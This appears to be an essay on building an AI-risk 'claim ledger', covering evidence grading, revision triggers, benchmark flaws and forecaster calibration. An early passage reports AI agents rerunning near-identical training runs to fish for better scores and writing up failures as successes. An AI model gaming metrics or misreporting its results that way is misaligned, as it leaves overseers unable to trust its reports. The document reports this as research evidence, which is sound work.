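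GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. With equal training time, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying methods it already knew. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". An author who trusted the models' write-ups would have recorded two successes, so Epoch AI's check of the runs matters as much as the test.

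Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw something similar in a contest to speed up the training of a small model, where none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Yet Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat human baselines, including one on training speed. GRADE lowers a grade only for unexplained differences, and these have a likely explanation, which is that the agents did well at improving a fixed score but badly at deciding what was worth trying.

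The evidence for claim B also starts with a rating of high. The judges in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment may have preferred their own approaches, but Epoch AI measured performance and reached a similar result, so the rating doesn't drop for bias. It drops one level for imprecision, because the two main tests cover only three research questions, and another for indirectness, because the tests used models from 2026 and the claim runs to the end of 2028. This lowers the rating to low. A grader who thinks two years is a very long time in AI could take off two levels for indirectness and rate the evidence very low.

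Nearly all of this evidence counts against today's agents, so an author who still gives claim B a probability of 0.60 is expecting agents to improve. Owen and Bye give some support for this expectation, writing that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. The grade doesn't show whether the evidence supports the claim or counts against it, so the row needs a note: "Current agents fail; the probability assumes rapid improvement."

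Testing later models will also require new questions. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on Epoch AI's test, but its training data probably included the human paper, so its score is weak evidence of its ability to invent.

### Claim C: developers' decisions

No experiment can yet show whether developers would let much better agents run research without human direction. The evidence consists of what companies report and what their leaders say, so its grade starts at low.

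The reports are hard to reconcile. Help Net Security reports that agents at OpenAI rarely did high-level planning between January and August 2026, while The Decoder reports that Anthropic put the human share of "directional decisions" in the single digits. The companies may differ, or Anthropic may be counting many small choices that OpenAI would not call planning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". This counts against claim C if Anthropic and its rivals act on it.

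All of this evidence concerns present agents or present intentions, while claim C assumes agents that can match human researchers. This indirectness alone reduces the grade to very low.

| Claim (illustrative) | Starts at | Lowered for | Considered but not lowered for | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | Imprecision: two projects | Inconsistency: frequent interventions at OpenAI | Moderate |
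| B | High | Imprecision: three questions; indirectness: 2026 models | Bias: judges who knew; inconsistency: success on narrow tasks | Low |
| C | Low | Indirectness: present agents and intentions | Inconsistency: conflicting company reports | Very low |

The fourth column lets a critic disagree with one judgment without rejecting the whole grade.

### Evidence that developers keep private

In medicine, publication bias mostly means that researchers never published some of their studies, whereas in AI the developer of the system in question often holds the missing evidence.

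In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing used to train Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law on advanced AI. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, revised his guess for one group of Claude models from the equivalent of 50,000 chips to about 25,000.

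Anthropic had already corrected an outsider in the same direction in March 2025, when it told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model (Willison, 2025). Repeated errors in one direction suggest bias, and averaging more estimates would not remove it if the estimators share assumptions. Outside estimates of private figures should therefore start at low certainty and lose a level for publication bias, even when they agree.

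A developer's own figure is better evidence, but the developer chooses what to release and how to word it. A claim about "most" of the year's models may exclude the largest ones, as Nesov pointed out. There is some reason to trust Anthropic here, because McCandlish also supported lowering the regulatory threshold to 10²⁵, which would bring more of the company's models under regulation. But the figures also make its researchers look very efficient, which is a reason for caution.

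Outside reviewers sometimes see evidence they are not allowed to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

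A ledger can handle this with two grades, one for the public evidence and one from reviewers who have also seen the unpublished evidence. Claim C might be graded "very low (public), low (reviewers with access)", with the reviewers' names and any redactions that affected their grade. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams, and to have them monitor measures such as how much research AI does. That could give claim C's second grade a better basis than company statements.

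### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Grades can do harm if officials act only on claims with good evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues more generally that a high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks, because researchers find it easier to study harms that have already happened and are simple to measure, and because companies decide what to disclose. The paper also points to the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s, which called for more evidence in order to delay regulation.

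One objection to the rules above is that evidence about a chatbot's errors in medical advice can get a high grade after one good experiment, while evidence about a loss of control that has never happened can hardly rise above low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one harm has high-grade evidence, a probability of 0.90 and a cost of $10 million. Another has very low-grade evidence, a probability of 0.01 and a cost of $10 billion. The expected costs are $9 million and $100 million, but an official who ignored everything graded below moderate would address only the first harm.

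In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that policy should be based on evidence and should help produce it where it is missing. Even when a risk is not yet well established, governments can encourage testing before release, require developers to disclose more about safety, monitor harms after release, and protect independent researchers who probe the systems.

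Casper and colleagues want much the same things. They call evidence irreplaceable and list 15 regulatory goals that would help governments find and study risks. The remaining disagreement is about what else to do while the evidence is poor. Waiting for better evidence can let a serious harm happen first, but acting on any sufficiently frightening theory could impose large costs to prevent dangers that don't exist, and could draw attention away from people AI is already harming. The history of tobacco doesn't settle this for AI, because the evidence against cigarettes was already strong when the industry was asking for more evidence.

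GRADE's developers faced a similar problem and kept the grade for evidence separate from the strength of a recommendation. Their guidance allows a strong recommendation on low-grade evidence in a few situations, such as when a patient's life is in danger or a treatment might cause catastrophic harm. A ledger's author can do the same by stating beside the grades that "very low" is not a reason to ignore a claim. Officials could then weigh the burden of each response. For example, requiring developers to report who approves their agents' research projects would be a small burden and would improve the evidence about claim C, whether or not the claim is true.

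## Writing revision triggers and acting on them

In ICD 203, ODNI already asks intelligence analysts for something close to a revision trigger. Their products should "identify indicators that, if detected, would alter judgments" and state how each major judgment compares with earlier ones. If a judgment has changed, the analyst should "make clear how new information or different reasoning led to" the new one.

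Neither rule mentions a threshold, a date or the size of the change. An analyst could comply by writing that signs of mobilization would alter the assessment, then decide after troops had moved whether the movement counted. In recurrent products such as daily crisis reports, ODNI wants analysts to note any change in their judgments, but they need not confirm that nothing has changed. That saves time in a daily report, but in a ledger, readers could not tell whether an author had checked and found nothing or had stopped checking.

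### The parts of a usable trigger

Claim B is that agents can devise methods as good as those of human researchers. The table compares a vague trigger for revising this claim with one that another person could check. It uses Epoch AI's test, in which models tried to match a training technique that humans had recently invented.

| Part | Vague trigger | Usable trigger (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
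| Observation | Agents make progress in research | A model new to the human method devises its own in a repeat of Epoch AI's test |
| Source | None | A report by Epoch AI or another group independent of the model's developer |
| Threshold | "Significant" progress | At least half of the human method's gain, with equal training time |
| Date | None | June 30, 2027 |
| Direction and size of change | "We will reconsider" | Raise B from 0.60 to 0.82 if a model reaches the threshold; lower it to 0.43 if none does |

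The words "with equal training time" matter because GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human gain, but only 15% when training time was equal. If the author had left those words out and set the threshold at 30%, people could have argued about whether the model had reached it.

The condition "new to the human method" is harder to meet than it looks because the original technique is now public, so the training data of most future models will probably include descriptions of it. A fair repeat needs another human method that its inventors have not yet published, and the author should state this requirement in the trigger.

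### How far the trigger should move the claim

To work out the size of the change, the author has to estimate the probability of a pass if claim B is true and if it is false. Suppose the estimates are 0.6 and 0.2. The first is well below 1 because B has until the end of 2028 to come true, so agents might still fall short in mid-2027. The second is above zero because a model might get half the gain by combining known tricks without being as inventive as a human researcher.

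A pass has probability 0.6 if B is true and 0.2 if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 3. A failure has probability 0.4 if B is true and 0.8 if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is one half. The odds on B start at 1.5 to 1.

| Result by June 30, 2027 (illustrative) | Chance of this result | New odds on B | New probability of B | Probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the threshold | 0.44 | 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
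| No model reaches it | 0.56 | 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

The 0.44 comes from 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.2. Rows A and C do not change. C is already conditional on B being true, so good news about B is not by itself a reason to change C.

As with any test, the two possible figures, weighted by their chances, average to the present 0.60 (0.44 × 0.82 + 0.56 × 0.43), so the author must be willing to lower B to 0.43 if nothing happens and the test fails. An author who raised B to 0.82 after a pass but left it at 0.60 after a failure would expect it to average 0.70 rather than 0.60.

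The lack of a pass should also lower B before the deadline. Suppose groups run such tests steadily from December 2026 to June 2027, so that half of the chance of a pass falls before mid-March. If none has passed by then, B should be down to about 0.54. Waiting until June 30 to make the whole change would leave B too high in the meantime.

But silence can also mean that nobody ran the test. Suppose the chance that somebody runs it is 0.70 whether or not B is true. A reader who knows only that no pass has appeared should lower the probability of B to about 0.50, since a model may have failed the test or nobody may have run it. The author can usually get a better estimate by finding out which happened. If nobody ran the test, the probability of B goes back to 0.60 and the record should read "not run". If a model took the test and failed, the probability falls to 0.43.

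Writing the trigger also reveals a mistake elsewhere in the ledger. Based on three laboratory tests, the author was about 90% confident that the probability of B would be between 0.30 and 0.80 at the end of 2027. That is inconsistent with a trigger that has a 0.44 chance of moving the probability to 0.82. If all four tests go ahead and their results are independent once we know whether B is true, the range has to widen to about 0.18 to 0.92.

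### How medicine decides when to update

Medicine has decades of experience with published conclusions that go out of date. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and any new trial might change the answer.

In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania and colleagues (2007) used signals much like revision triggers to track 100 reviews. These included a change of at least 50% in the size of a main effect, a change in statistical significance, and new information about harm. They defined even the softer signals in advance. In an appendix, Shojania (2007) counted a new trial as "pivotal" if it was at least three times as large as any earlier one or appeared in one of five leading journals.

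The median review lasted 5.5 years before a signal appeared, but 23% had one within two years. For 7%, a signal had already appeared by the day of publication, because a review can be published months or years after its team last searched for studies. A ledger's author should therefore record the date of the last search for evidence as well as the date of the entry.

Cochrane used to tell review teams to update their reviews every two years. French, McDonald and colleagues (2005) checked what happened to 362 Cochrane reviews between 1998 and 2002 in *Investing in updating*. Teams updated 254 of them, and 23 of those (9%) reached a different conclusion. All 23 were among the 137 updates that added new studies. For the other 117 updates, the teams repeated their searches, found nothing to add, and changed nothing of substance.

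Later counts of changed conclusions were lower still. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* looked at Cochrane reviews from 2010 and found changed conclusions in 8 of 204 updates that had pooled results for a main outcome. Jaidee, Moher and Laopaiboon (2010), in *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes*, found changed conclusions in 2 of 54 pregnancy and childbirth reviews whose numbers had changed.

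These figures may understate the value of updating, because reviewers can learn from new trials without changing a conclusion stated in words. In five of the 54 pregnancy reviews, the estimated effect switched direction, from helpful to harmful or the reverse, but none of the five changed its conclusion. Some of these effects may have been too uncertain to support a conclusion either way. If the reviews had stated probabilities, though, readers could have seen whether the new trials changed them.

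French and colleagues' data also show that a single numerical trigger can perform badly. In 119 reviews with comparable results, statistical significance changed in 11, and only four of those 11 reviews changed their conclusions. Ten other reviews changed their conclusions without any change in significance, mostly because of an outcome other than the main one. Using significance as the only trigger would have produced seven false alarms and missed ten of the 14 changed conclusions.

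Cochrane has given up on fixed rules. Garner, Hopewell and colleagues (2016), in *When and how to update systematic reviews*, describe how it went from updating whenever new evidence appeared, to updating every two years, to updating by need and priority. Their panel of reviewers, editors and guideline writers agreed on three steps:

1. Check that people still need an answer to the question and that the review used sound methods.
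2. Look for new studies, new methods or new information about old studies.
3. Judge whether any of this would change the findings or the review's credibility.

Each review then gets a public status, such as "up to date", "update pending" or "no update planned", with a reason. The panel also wants authors to report how the findings differ between editions, and publishers to keep the old editions available.

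Garner and colleagues write that "mechanical rules appear unworkable", which is a serious objection to numerical triggers. A ledger differs from a review partly because rechecking one row takes far less work than redoing a review. Still, the panel is right that nobody can list all the relevant news in advance. An author can partly answer the objection by treating the figure in the trigger as a default. When the trigger fires, the author either enters that figure or publishes a different one and explains why, and both figures stay in the record. The author also needs to set a regular date to look for evidence that no trigger mentions.

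Rows that look settled need this check too. The GRADE approach gives an update lower priority when the existing evidence is high-certainty, which is sensible on average. But Garner and colleagues recall that the evidence for giving steroids to women in preterm labor seemed so strong that no more trials were needed. In 2015, a large trial found that promoting their use in low- and middle-income countries had increased newborn deaths.

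### Whether anyone keeps the record current

A living systematic review is medicine's closest equivalent to a claim ledger. Its authors promise to keep monitoring the research and add important evidence as it appears. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, checked how well 25 teams had kept that promise by June 2023. Thirteen had never updated their reviews, eight had done so once, and four more than once. Of the six teams that had planned an update every four to six months, one kept to the schedule.

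Twenty of the 25 reviews still carried the "living" label. In the 16 of these on treatment or prevention, De Silva and colleagues counted 119 missing trials that probably belonged in the reviews, about as many as the 118 that the review authors had already assessed. This supports the suspicion that a review can keep the label after its authors stop updating it. Some review authors thought their conclusions were still right but said they had no easy way to tell readers so.

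The authors weren't responsible for all of the delays. Before October 2021, Cochrane published 18 of 19 submissions within three months, but after that it published none of 13 that quickly. Authors also described losing their funding and going back to their normal jobs as the emergency faded.

*The life and death of living systematic reviews* (2023) found a similar pattern in 76 reviews, which had a median of two versions each. Teams that produced updates were usually close to schedule, with a typical gap 1.12 times the planned one. But of the 19 reviews with both a schedule and at least one update, eight had gone more than three times the planned interval without another update. Teams seem to keep to schedule for a while and then stop. None of the 76 reviews carried a notice that it had been retired.

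Long-running updates are possible. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) cites the Pan American Health Organization's review of COVID-19 treatments, which grew from 44 studies to 924 trials over 48 updates. A public health agency supported that review, whereas most AI risk analyses have one or two authors, who will be working on something else within a year.

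A ledger should therefore name the person who will check it and show the date of the last check, even if that check changed nothing. It also needs a closing date. The illustrative ledger could close on December 31, 2028, the deadline for its claims, or earlier if its author misses two checks in a row. A closed ledger is still useful as a record, as long as readers don't mistake its figures for current ones.

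### Benchmarks that wear out

Benchmarks are convenient sources for triggers because they produce a number on a known scale, but triggers based on them can go wrong, as SWE-bench Verified shows. OpenAI released this set of 500 problems from open-source software projects in August 2024. A model reads a problem description and changes the code, and it passes if the changed code satisfies tests the model has not seen.

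By February 2026, OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved reliably. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws. Some tests required a function name that was not in the problem description, and others checked for features that were not in it. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also reproduce some of the problems or their official solutions from memory.

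Suppose an author had written in 2025, "If a model scores 90% on SWE-bench Verified, raise claim A to 0.98." The audit found about 82 badly flawed problems among the benchmark's 500, which leaves at most 418 sound ones. A model must solve 450 problems to score 90%, so it would have to pass at least 32 of the flawed ones. OpenAI had seen GPT-5.2 solve 31 tasks that looked almost impossible, and in one of them the model's reasoning included details from the software's later release notes. A score of 90% would therefore have met the trigger partly because of memorized information.

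A score can also rise because the testers improve their testing setup. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which labels the benchmark "flawed", records a major upgrade in February 2026 to the tools and limits that models work with, after which scores rose significantly. A trigger that depends on a score should therefore specify the version of the test.

Even a sound score may not measure what the claim describes. METR (2026) asked four software maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and reported that many were not good enough to accept. A trigger based on maintainers' decisions would be slower and more expensive to check, but closer to what "doing the engineering" means.

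Replacing a worn-out benchmark is also risky, because the new one may be flawed. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. An author who had simply switched to SWE-bench Pro would have had to replace it by summer.

Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that nobody should trust a leaderboard without an audit trail, including checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of the problems. An author can apply this by writing a trigger that counts only scores on problems that have passed an audit. The trigger should also become void if the maintainers withdraw the benchmark or an audit finds more than, say, 10% of its tasks broken. Voiding a trigger doesn't change the probability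 unless the author had already relied on the bad scores, in which case the author should reconsider both the probability and the evidence grade.

### Moved thresholds and one-way triggers

Suppose a model recovers 52% of the human gain in May 2027, and the ledger's author decides that the 50% threshold was too easy and should have been 75%. The author may be right, perhaps because the human method in that round was weak. But the author probably wouldn't have looked for this problem if the model had scored 48%.

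An author who explains away every pass and accepts every failure will expect B to average 0.44 × 0.60 + 0.56 × 0.43 = 0.50, a fall of ten points caused entirely by how the author treats the evidence. An author who explains away the failures instead will expect the average of 0.70 calculated earlier.

Authors still need a way to fix a bad threshold. Before any result is known, they can change it as long as they date the change and keep the old version. After a result, they should apply the old threshold first and enter any correction separately. The record might then show B going from 0.60 to 0.82 on one line and from 0.82 to 0.70 on the next, with the complaint about the weak human method beside the second change. A reader who rejects the complaint can go back to 0.82.

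It is easy to write a one-way trigger by accident. In all four sample entries based on public AI risk documents, the triggers could only lower the probability. One entry gave a probability of 0.90 to the claim that OpenAI's system would stop a model's output within 35 seconds in at least 99 of 100 drills during 2027, and lowered it to 0.60 if any drill in the first half of the year took longer. If the author thinks there is a 0.20 chance of such a slow drill, then the probability must rise to 0.975 after six months without one, because 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.975 = 0.90.

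Filling in both results for every row catches this mistake. In each row of the next table, the average of the two possible revised probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, equals the present probability, apart from rounding.

| Claim (illustrative) | Revision trigger | Chance it fires | If it fires | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, now 0.95 | By June 30, 2027, an outside group reports that agents finished the engineering unaided on fewer than two of ten unpublished projects | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
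| B, now 0.60 | By June 30, 2027, a model new to the human method recovers at least half of its gain in a repeat of Epoch AI's test | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| C, now 0.50 | By December 31, 2027, at least two of the three leading developers adopt a public rule that a person must approve every research project agents start | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The figures for A and B in the last column assume that somebody runs the tests. Claim C can be checked by searching the developers' policies, without a test, so a lack of reports about it is easier to interpret. Its trigger changes the figure very little because developers can drop such rules as well as adopt them.

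### Revision triggers and action thresholds

AI developers already publish if-then commitments, which resemble revision triggers. In these, a developer promises to add particular safeguards or hold back a model if the model shows a certain dangerous ability. This is an action threshold, because the developer commits to act whether or not the finding changes anyone's beliefs.

Suppose a developer is already 95% sure that its next model could help a beginner build a biological weapon. A test that confirms this will hardly change the estimate, but it should still trigger the promised safeguards. By contrast, a pass in the repeat of Epoch AI's test would greatly change confidence in claim B but would not require anyone to act.

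Combining the estimate and the commitment in one rule can corrupt the estimate. If raising a probability above 0.10 automatically delays a profitable release, the staff who set that probability have a reason to keep it at 0.09. This is harder to do unnoticed when the estimate and the commitment are in separate columns and different people are responsible for them. A bad test can still undermine both columns. OpenAI uses evaluations in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, it warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

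Developers also revise their commitments, and outsiders may not be able to tell why. Anthropic had promised to meet a stricter security standard before deploying models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that process a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it was applying the narrowed standard.

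Anthropic disclosed the amendment, and there can be good reasons to narrow a promise that covers too much. But the company had not published a probability that an insider would steal a model, so critics could not tell whether it now thought such a theft less likely or had decided that preventing one was not worthwhile. If a ledger had shown the same probability before and after May 14, they could have ruled out the first explanation.

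## Scoring the ledger against what happened

Once enough time has passed, an author can check a ledger's probabilities and evidence grades against what happened. If the probabilities were calibrated, about 60% of the claims rated 0.60 came true. If the grades were informative, highly graded claims changed less than poorly graded ones. The best data come from medicine for grades and from national security for probabilities. AI forecasters now have a record too, and most of them underestimated the speed of progress.

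### Whether highly graded evidence changes less

Gartlehner and colleagues tested GRADE on partial evidence whose later results were already known. They took 50 bodies of evidence from Cochrane reviews, each with more than eight randomized trials and a grade of high, and treated the final estimates as correct. They then cut each one back to earlier stages, such as the first four or six trials, which produced 160 partial bodies of evidence. Thirteen professional reviewers graded these without knowing the later results, with two reviewers assigned to each.

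An early estimate counted as stable if it was close to the final one in size and had the same statistical significance. The researchers used three definitions of "close". In a separate survey, 208 people who write or use systematic reviews had said how often they expected results of each grade to stay stable.

| Grade | Bodies of evidence | Expected to be stable | Were stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17 | At least 86% | 71% to 76% |
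| Moderate | 68 | A range that includes 71% | About as expected |
| Low | 51 | At most 60% | More than expected |
| Very low | 24 | At most 33% | 54% or more |

Results with high grades remained stable less often than expected, and results with the lowest grades did so more often than expected. The first finding is weak, because only 17 results had a high grade and they would have met the expectation if two or three more of them had remained stable. The second is better supported, and Gartlehner and colleagues concluded that many low grades "appear to be too strict".

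They also calculated a C index, which measures how well the grades separate results that held from results that changed. They paired every result that held with every result that changed. A pair scores 1 if the result that held had the better grade, 0.5 if the grades were equal, and 0 if it had the worse grade. The C index is the average score. Grades that separate the two groups perfectly get 1, and grades assigned at random get about 0.5.

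Suppose three claims held, graded high, moderate and low, and two changed, graded moderate and very low. Pairing each claim that held with each claim that changed gives six pairs. A pair scores 1 if the claim that held had the higher grade, 0.5 if the grades were equal, and 0 otherwise. The high claim scores 2 across its two pairs, the moderate claim 1.5, and the low claim 1. The total is 4.5 out of 6, so the C index is 0.75.

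GRADE's C index was between 0.56 and 0.58, depending on the definition of stability. Someone who used the grades to guess which of two results would hold would have been right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Inconsistent grading may explain part of this. The reliability of the paired reviewers was only 0.56, and nearly half of the 13 reviewers had used GRADE on five reviews or fewer.

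Djulbegovic and colleagues (2024), in *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, compared 150 Cochrane reviews with real rather than reconstructed updates that included new data. They checked whether the main result kept its direction and statistical significance.

| Original grade | Reviews | Same direction and significance after the update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
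| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

High-grade results were clearly the most stable, but very low-grade results were as stable as moderate ones. The median high-grade estimate of effect size changed by a factor of 1.06, and the medians for the other grades changed by factors of 1.12 to 1.33, in no consistent order.

From these counts, the C index for the second study is about 0.60. The result held in 113 reviews and changed in 37, which makes 4,181 pairs of one review that held and one that changed. Merging the three lower grades into one reduces the index only slightly, to 0.59, and among those three grades alone it is 0.52. Almost all of GRADE's power to predict change therefore comes from the distinction between "high" and the lower grades.

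Both studies are limited because neither could observe the true effect of a treatment. A biased estimate can stay the same for years if every new trial repeats the same flaw. Some stability is also automatic, because the later estimate normally includes the earlier trials.

The studies disagree about high grades. Djulbegovic and colleagues found that 93% of high-graded results were stable, while Gartlehner and colleagues found 71% to 76%. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since Gartlehner and colleagues also required the size of the effect to stay similar. They also compared early results with the end of a long series of trials, whereas an ordinary update may add only a trial or two. Their method may also have made low-graded results look more stable than they usually are, because they sampled only questions on which the evidence eventually became strong. But Djulbegovic and colleagues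 did not sample that way, and three-quarters of their very low-graded results held too.

A ledger therefore needs only two grades to forecast stability, but hardly any AI claim would earn the upper one. All three claims in the illustrative ledger would get the lower grade, although A's evidence is rated moderate and C's very low. Judging by medicine's record, that difference would barely help a reader predict which claim is more likely to change.

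The reasons behind a grade seem to be more informative than the grade itself. In the 2024 study, 93.2% of results with no serious problem in the evidence held, compared with 74.5% of those with one problem, 68.2% with two and 61.5% with three. An author can keep the four labels as shorthand for how much is wrong with the evidence, as long as the reasons appear beside them. The range next to each probability should provide the forecast of change. These ranges are easy to check, because about nine in ten of the author's 90% ranges should contain the later figure.

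Low grades are likely to need rewriting. Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues compared 207 pairs of original and updated reviews in *Comparison of Changes in High-Quality vs Low-Quality Evidence*, and found that low and very low grades had about twice the odds of changing as moderate and high grades. The estimated effects did not shift systematically in either direction when the grades changed, so an author who upgrades the evidence for claim B should not assume that the claim's probability will rise too.

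### Officials who were too sure and analysts who were not sure enough

For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defense colleges, who came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

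The respondents were badly overconfident. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, where lower is better, and 68% of them scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. They did have some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their excessive certainty cancelled out the benefit. If they had been less certain about every answer, 96% of them would have scored better.

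Asking for words instead of numbers did not help. Statements that officials called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Filling in a ledger's probability column therefore does not by itself improve anyone's judgment, but feedback might. Friedman showed some of the officials a two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been, and their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not see it. That is a real gain for two minutes' work, although their average was still worse than 0.25.

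Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found the opposite error among Canadian analysts. They scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa had made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts attached numbers to their forecasts in internal drafts, and 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The mean Brier score was 0.074, which Mandel and Barnes broke into parts:

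0.240 (uncertainty) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.016 (miscalibration) = 0.074

The first figure is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the overall rate at which events occurred. The second is the credit for distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. The third is the penalty for probabilities that did not match the actual frequencies. Most of that small penalty came from underconfidence, because events the analysts called likely happened more often than they had predicted.

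Several differences between the settings could explain the contrast. Friedman's officials worked quickly and alone on questions someone else had chosen. The Canadians wrote about regions they knew well, chose what to forecast, consulted colleagues and had to defend each number to a manager. Mandel and Barnes think this accountability encouraged caution, since the analysts were most underconfident on the harder and more important questions.

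Easy questions, which also tend to produce underconfidence, explain the Canadian data poorly because the harder forecasts were more underconfident. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same researchers, scored 2,013 forecasts expressed in words. It again found underconfidence, and no sign that easy topics explained the analysts' skill.

The Canadian result depends on which forecasts could be scored. Mandel and Barnes excluded about 20% of the numerical forecasts because their wording was too vague to determine the outcome. When they included these forecasts with intermediate outcomes, the mean score rose only to 0.090. That is reassuring, but a ledger with vaguer claims might not do as well on the same check.

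An AI risk author is somewhere between these groups. A public ledger brings some accountability, but few authors have a manager who questions each number, and many of their claims take years to settle. It would be a mistake to use a correction from either study. Mandel and Barnes reduced the average gap from perfect calibration from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 0.75 to 0.90. They fitted and tested that correction on the same forecasts, and they warned other organizations not to copy it without studying their own record first. Most intelligence organizations do not track their accuracy, according to Mandel and Irwin (2021) in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, so few have a record to study.

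### How AI forecasts have turned out

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity, and tested whether they could persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had settled, and the organizers have scored them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

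| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Actual score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Actual score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did, so someone who had trusted both groups equally should shift toward the experts on AI by that factor. The outcomes in the four rows are closer to one test than four, because they all resulted from AI improving faster than almost anyone expected. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives a factor of more than 60, would therefore overstate the evidence for the experts.

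Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about climate technology. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed nothing would change or current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate. An author could use this method with little effort by asking several people to fill in the probability column separately and publishing their median beside the author's own figures.

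Forecasts made since then have mostly erred in the same direction, underestimating AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
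| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

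Todd found that only company leaders were generally too optimistic, and not by much. Events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment. An author who responds to this record by raising every AI probability would be overcorrecting, because forecasts of what AI can do have failed in a different way from forecasts of how it affects society. Claims A and B are about what AI can do, while claim C, about what developers will choose to do, is closer to a forecast about society.

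An author can make a scorecard give almost any impression by choosing which forecasts to include. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. Only one of the five that had settled by September 2026 was a hit. The misses included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would write 90% of code in 2025. This doesn't contradict Todd's finding, because loud predictions are usually bold. Whoever keeps a claim ledger should score every row, including rows dropped along the way.

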